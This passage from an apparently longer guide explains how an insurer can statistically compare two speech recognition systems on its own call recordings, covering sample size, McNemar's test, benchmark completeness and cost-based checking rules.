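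Sometimes a firm has no data of its own to match. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that claims about future performance need assumptions that connect the test data to future use. If nobody can justify those assumptions, testing a system in chosen scenarios still supports a narrower claim about how it performed in them. An insurer about to open an office in Kathmandu could pay Nepali speakers to act out common insurance claims and report how the systems did, without calling the result an expected error rate. One practitioner whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed was happy with speech recognition benchmarks but still wanted speakers of each language to spend a couple of hours trying hard to break the system.

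The paper on regulation adds that past conversations with a chatbot don't determine what users will write next, since their messages depend partly on the chatbot's replies and the product's design. Future inputs are easier to predict for transcription, because customers don't see the transcript while they talk. Last month's calls are therefore a reasonable guide to next month's unless the customers or the phone system change.

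### How many of its own calls the insurer needs

Our insurer already has recordings, so it can test both systems on them. The amount of test data it needs depends on the smallest difference that would change its decision. Suppose System 2 costs more, and the insurer would pay the extra only for an improvement of at least 5 percentage points. It adopts the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

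Miller gives a formula for the number of items. For right-or-wrong answers it depends on the disagreement rate $d$, the share of clips that exactly one system gets right. On each clip, System 2's result minus System 1's is 1, 0 or −1. If System 2's true lead is $\delta$, this difference has mean $\delta$ and variance $d - \delta^2$. With $d = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the insurer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1475}{0.0025} \approx 460$$

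clips that both systems have processed. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Disagreement rate | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 310 | 70 |
| 15% | 1,300 | 460 | 110 |
| 25% | 2,170 | 780 | 190 |

A small pilot can provide a rough disagreement rate. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests using validation data, past results or, failing those, moderate assumptions. It also warns that small tests exaggerate the differences they find. In its example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A test with 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting this preference, but a test with 25 people has only about a 30% chance. When the smaller test does detect the preference, it tends to overstate it, because only an unusually lopsided sample reaches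 significance.

Public benchmarks can also be too small. Card and colleagues estimated that MRPC, a language test with 1,725 items, could reliably detect only improvements of at least 1.62 points over the best system of the time, but the improvements that papers claimed on it averaged 0.63 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in one public comparison of several models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Ranking one place lower on a leaderboard is therefore not a good enough reason for the insurer to drop a system from its shortlist. If the insurer tests five systems locally, it has ten pairs to compare and needs a similar correction.

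The 460 clips should come from 460 different calls. Clips from the same call share a speaker and a phone line, so each additional clip adds less information than one from a new call. If the insurer took five clips from each call, and the differences between the systems had a correlation of 0.2 within calls, it would need $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as many clips, or about 830.

A test should also use recordings prepared the way the finished product will prepare them. On Beck and colleagues' recordings, Phi-4 had a word error rate of 9.2% when people had divided the audio into short segments and 18.8% when it was cut into fixed 60-second chunks. The same change lowered Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate from 7.9% to 7.4%. A test on carefully divided recordings would therefore be a poor guide to how a model would perform in a product that cuts them every minute.

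If the insurer just wants to rank the two systems, it needs reference transcripts only for the clips on which their names, numbers or dates differ. On the other clips, both systems are right or both are wrong, so those clips can't affect the lead. To check a system against the 90% target, however, the insurer needs a reference transcript for every clip.

Suppose the insurer selects 350 calls at random from group A and 150 from group B, takes one clip from each call, and gets these results.

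| Group | Clips | System 1 right | System 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 322 (92.0%) | 315 (90.0%) |
| B | 150 | 66 (44.0%) | 126 (84.0%) |
| Both | 500 | 388 (77.6%) | 441 (88.2%) |

System 2 alone is right on 78 clips and System 1 alone on 25. The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, looks only at these disagreements:

$$\frac{(78 - 25)^2}{78 + 25} \approx 27.3.$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is very unlikely to explain System 2's lead. The lead is 10.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.7 to 14.5, all above the 5 points that would justify the higher price. System 2's score of 88.2% has an interval of about 85.4% to 91.0%, so the test doesn't show that the system reaches 90%.

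### Does the evidence determine the action?

The insurer could have asked earlier whether the benchmark was capable of settling its choice. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, call a benchmark complete for a decision if all candidates with the same benchmark evidence call for the same action. Let $E(s)$ be the evidence about candidate $s$ and $D(s)$ the right action for it. The benchmark is complete if there is a rule $\varphi$ such that

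$$D(s) = \varphi(E(s))$$

for every candidate, so that a buyer who knows only the evidence can always work out the right action. Two candidates with the same evidence but different right actions are enough to prove that a benchmark is incomplete.

System 1 got 931 of the 980 clips from group A right and 8 of the 20 from group B, for a total of 939. A hypothetical System 3 that got 921 and 18 right would have the same total, so a leaderboard that publishes only the average would show 93.9% for both. If their scores on each group stayed the same, System 1 would score 78.5% on the insurer's mix of callers and System 3 would score 92.8%. An insurer that requires 90% should therefore reject System 1 and consider System 3, but it can't distinguish them by applying any formula to the average. It needs separate scores for the two groups.

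Mansouri and Arai ran a simulation to show how badly a well-calibrated benchmark can mislead. Their prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained 94.98% of the values of the response that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the values of another response, which the decision depended on and the benchmark did not measure. Intervals calibrated on that second response contained 94.42% of its values, so the method worked when calibrated on the right data. The insurer would make the same mistake if it applied a margin of error from audiobooks to phone calls.

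Even when predictions of the benchmark's measured response had no error, the evidence was enough to determine the right action for only 45.4% of candidates in the most difficult setting. But Mansouri and Arai set how much of the decision depended on something the benchmark missed, so their figures show that this can happen but not how often it happens with real benchmarks.

They also used real data, including Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds. They treated seven tests as the benchmark and based the decision on an eighth. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% were mixed, meaning that their members differed on the eighth. Yet following the majority in each group gave the wrong decision for only 1.19% of new compounds. A single exception makes a group mixed, so an incomplete benchmark can still lead to the right decision nearly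 all the time.

A more careful rule required the eighth test for all but the clear cases. This cut wrong decisions to 0.027%, but more than 99% of the compounds needed the extra test. The rule would be worthwhile only if a test cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision. In a similar experiment on materials, using the benchmark alone led to wrong decisions in 20.3% of cases, and the extra measurement was worth up to 20.7% of the cost of a mistake. Buyers should therefore compare the cost of the missing measurement with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent, rather than reject a benchmark just because it is incomplete.

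That comparison favours the local test for the insurer. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 calls a year, each with one clip of the kind it tested, and a wrong name, number or date costs it $10 on average. A difference of 10.6 points is then worth about $106,000 a year, much more than transcribing 500 short clips should cost.

### What the insurer should do with the result

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish interpreting a score from using it, because a correct interpretation doesn't by itself justify acting on it. The insurer has good evidence that System 2 is more accurate on its calls, but it still has to decide whether to let the system work unsupervised.

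The decision rule should reflect the costs of errors and checking. System 2 gets 11.8% of clips wrong, so at $10 per error the expected loss is $1.18 per clip. If a staff member can check a clip against the recording for 80 cents and catches every error, checking costs less than leaving the errors in. This holds even at the lower end of the confidence interval, where 9% of clips are wrong and the expected loss is 90 cents per clip.

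The rule should also be fair to subgroups. Without checks, System 2 would make errors on 16% of clips from group B and 10% from group A. The insurer could check only group B's calls, but it would then have to sort customers by accent, which might itself be unfair. Checking every transcript avoids this and is still worth the money. However, staff who see seven or eight correct transcripts for every wrong one may stop reading carefully, and the checks would then save less than calculated.

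Mansouri and Arai want benchmark reports to state what evidence they rest on, which action it supports, what it leaves open and what it would cost to find out. The insurer's statement could read:

> We tested both systems on one clip from each of 500 customer calls recorded in October 2026. System 2 got every name, number and date right in 88.2% of clips (95% confidence interval 85.4% to 91.0%), and System 1 in 77.6%. This supports choosing System 2 for calls with our current mix of customers, of whom 30% belong to group B. The test does not show that System 2 meets our 90% target. For group B, it scored 84% (interval about 78% to 90%). Staff will therefore check names, numbers and dates in every transcript. To estimate the overall score to within 2 points, we would need about 1,000 clips. We have not tested the systems on callers from outside our current markets. We will repeat the test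 if our customers, our phone system or the software changes. We did not rely on the public benchmark's overall ranking, which puts System 1 first, because only 2% of its clips come from group B.
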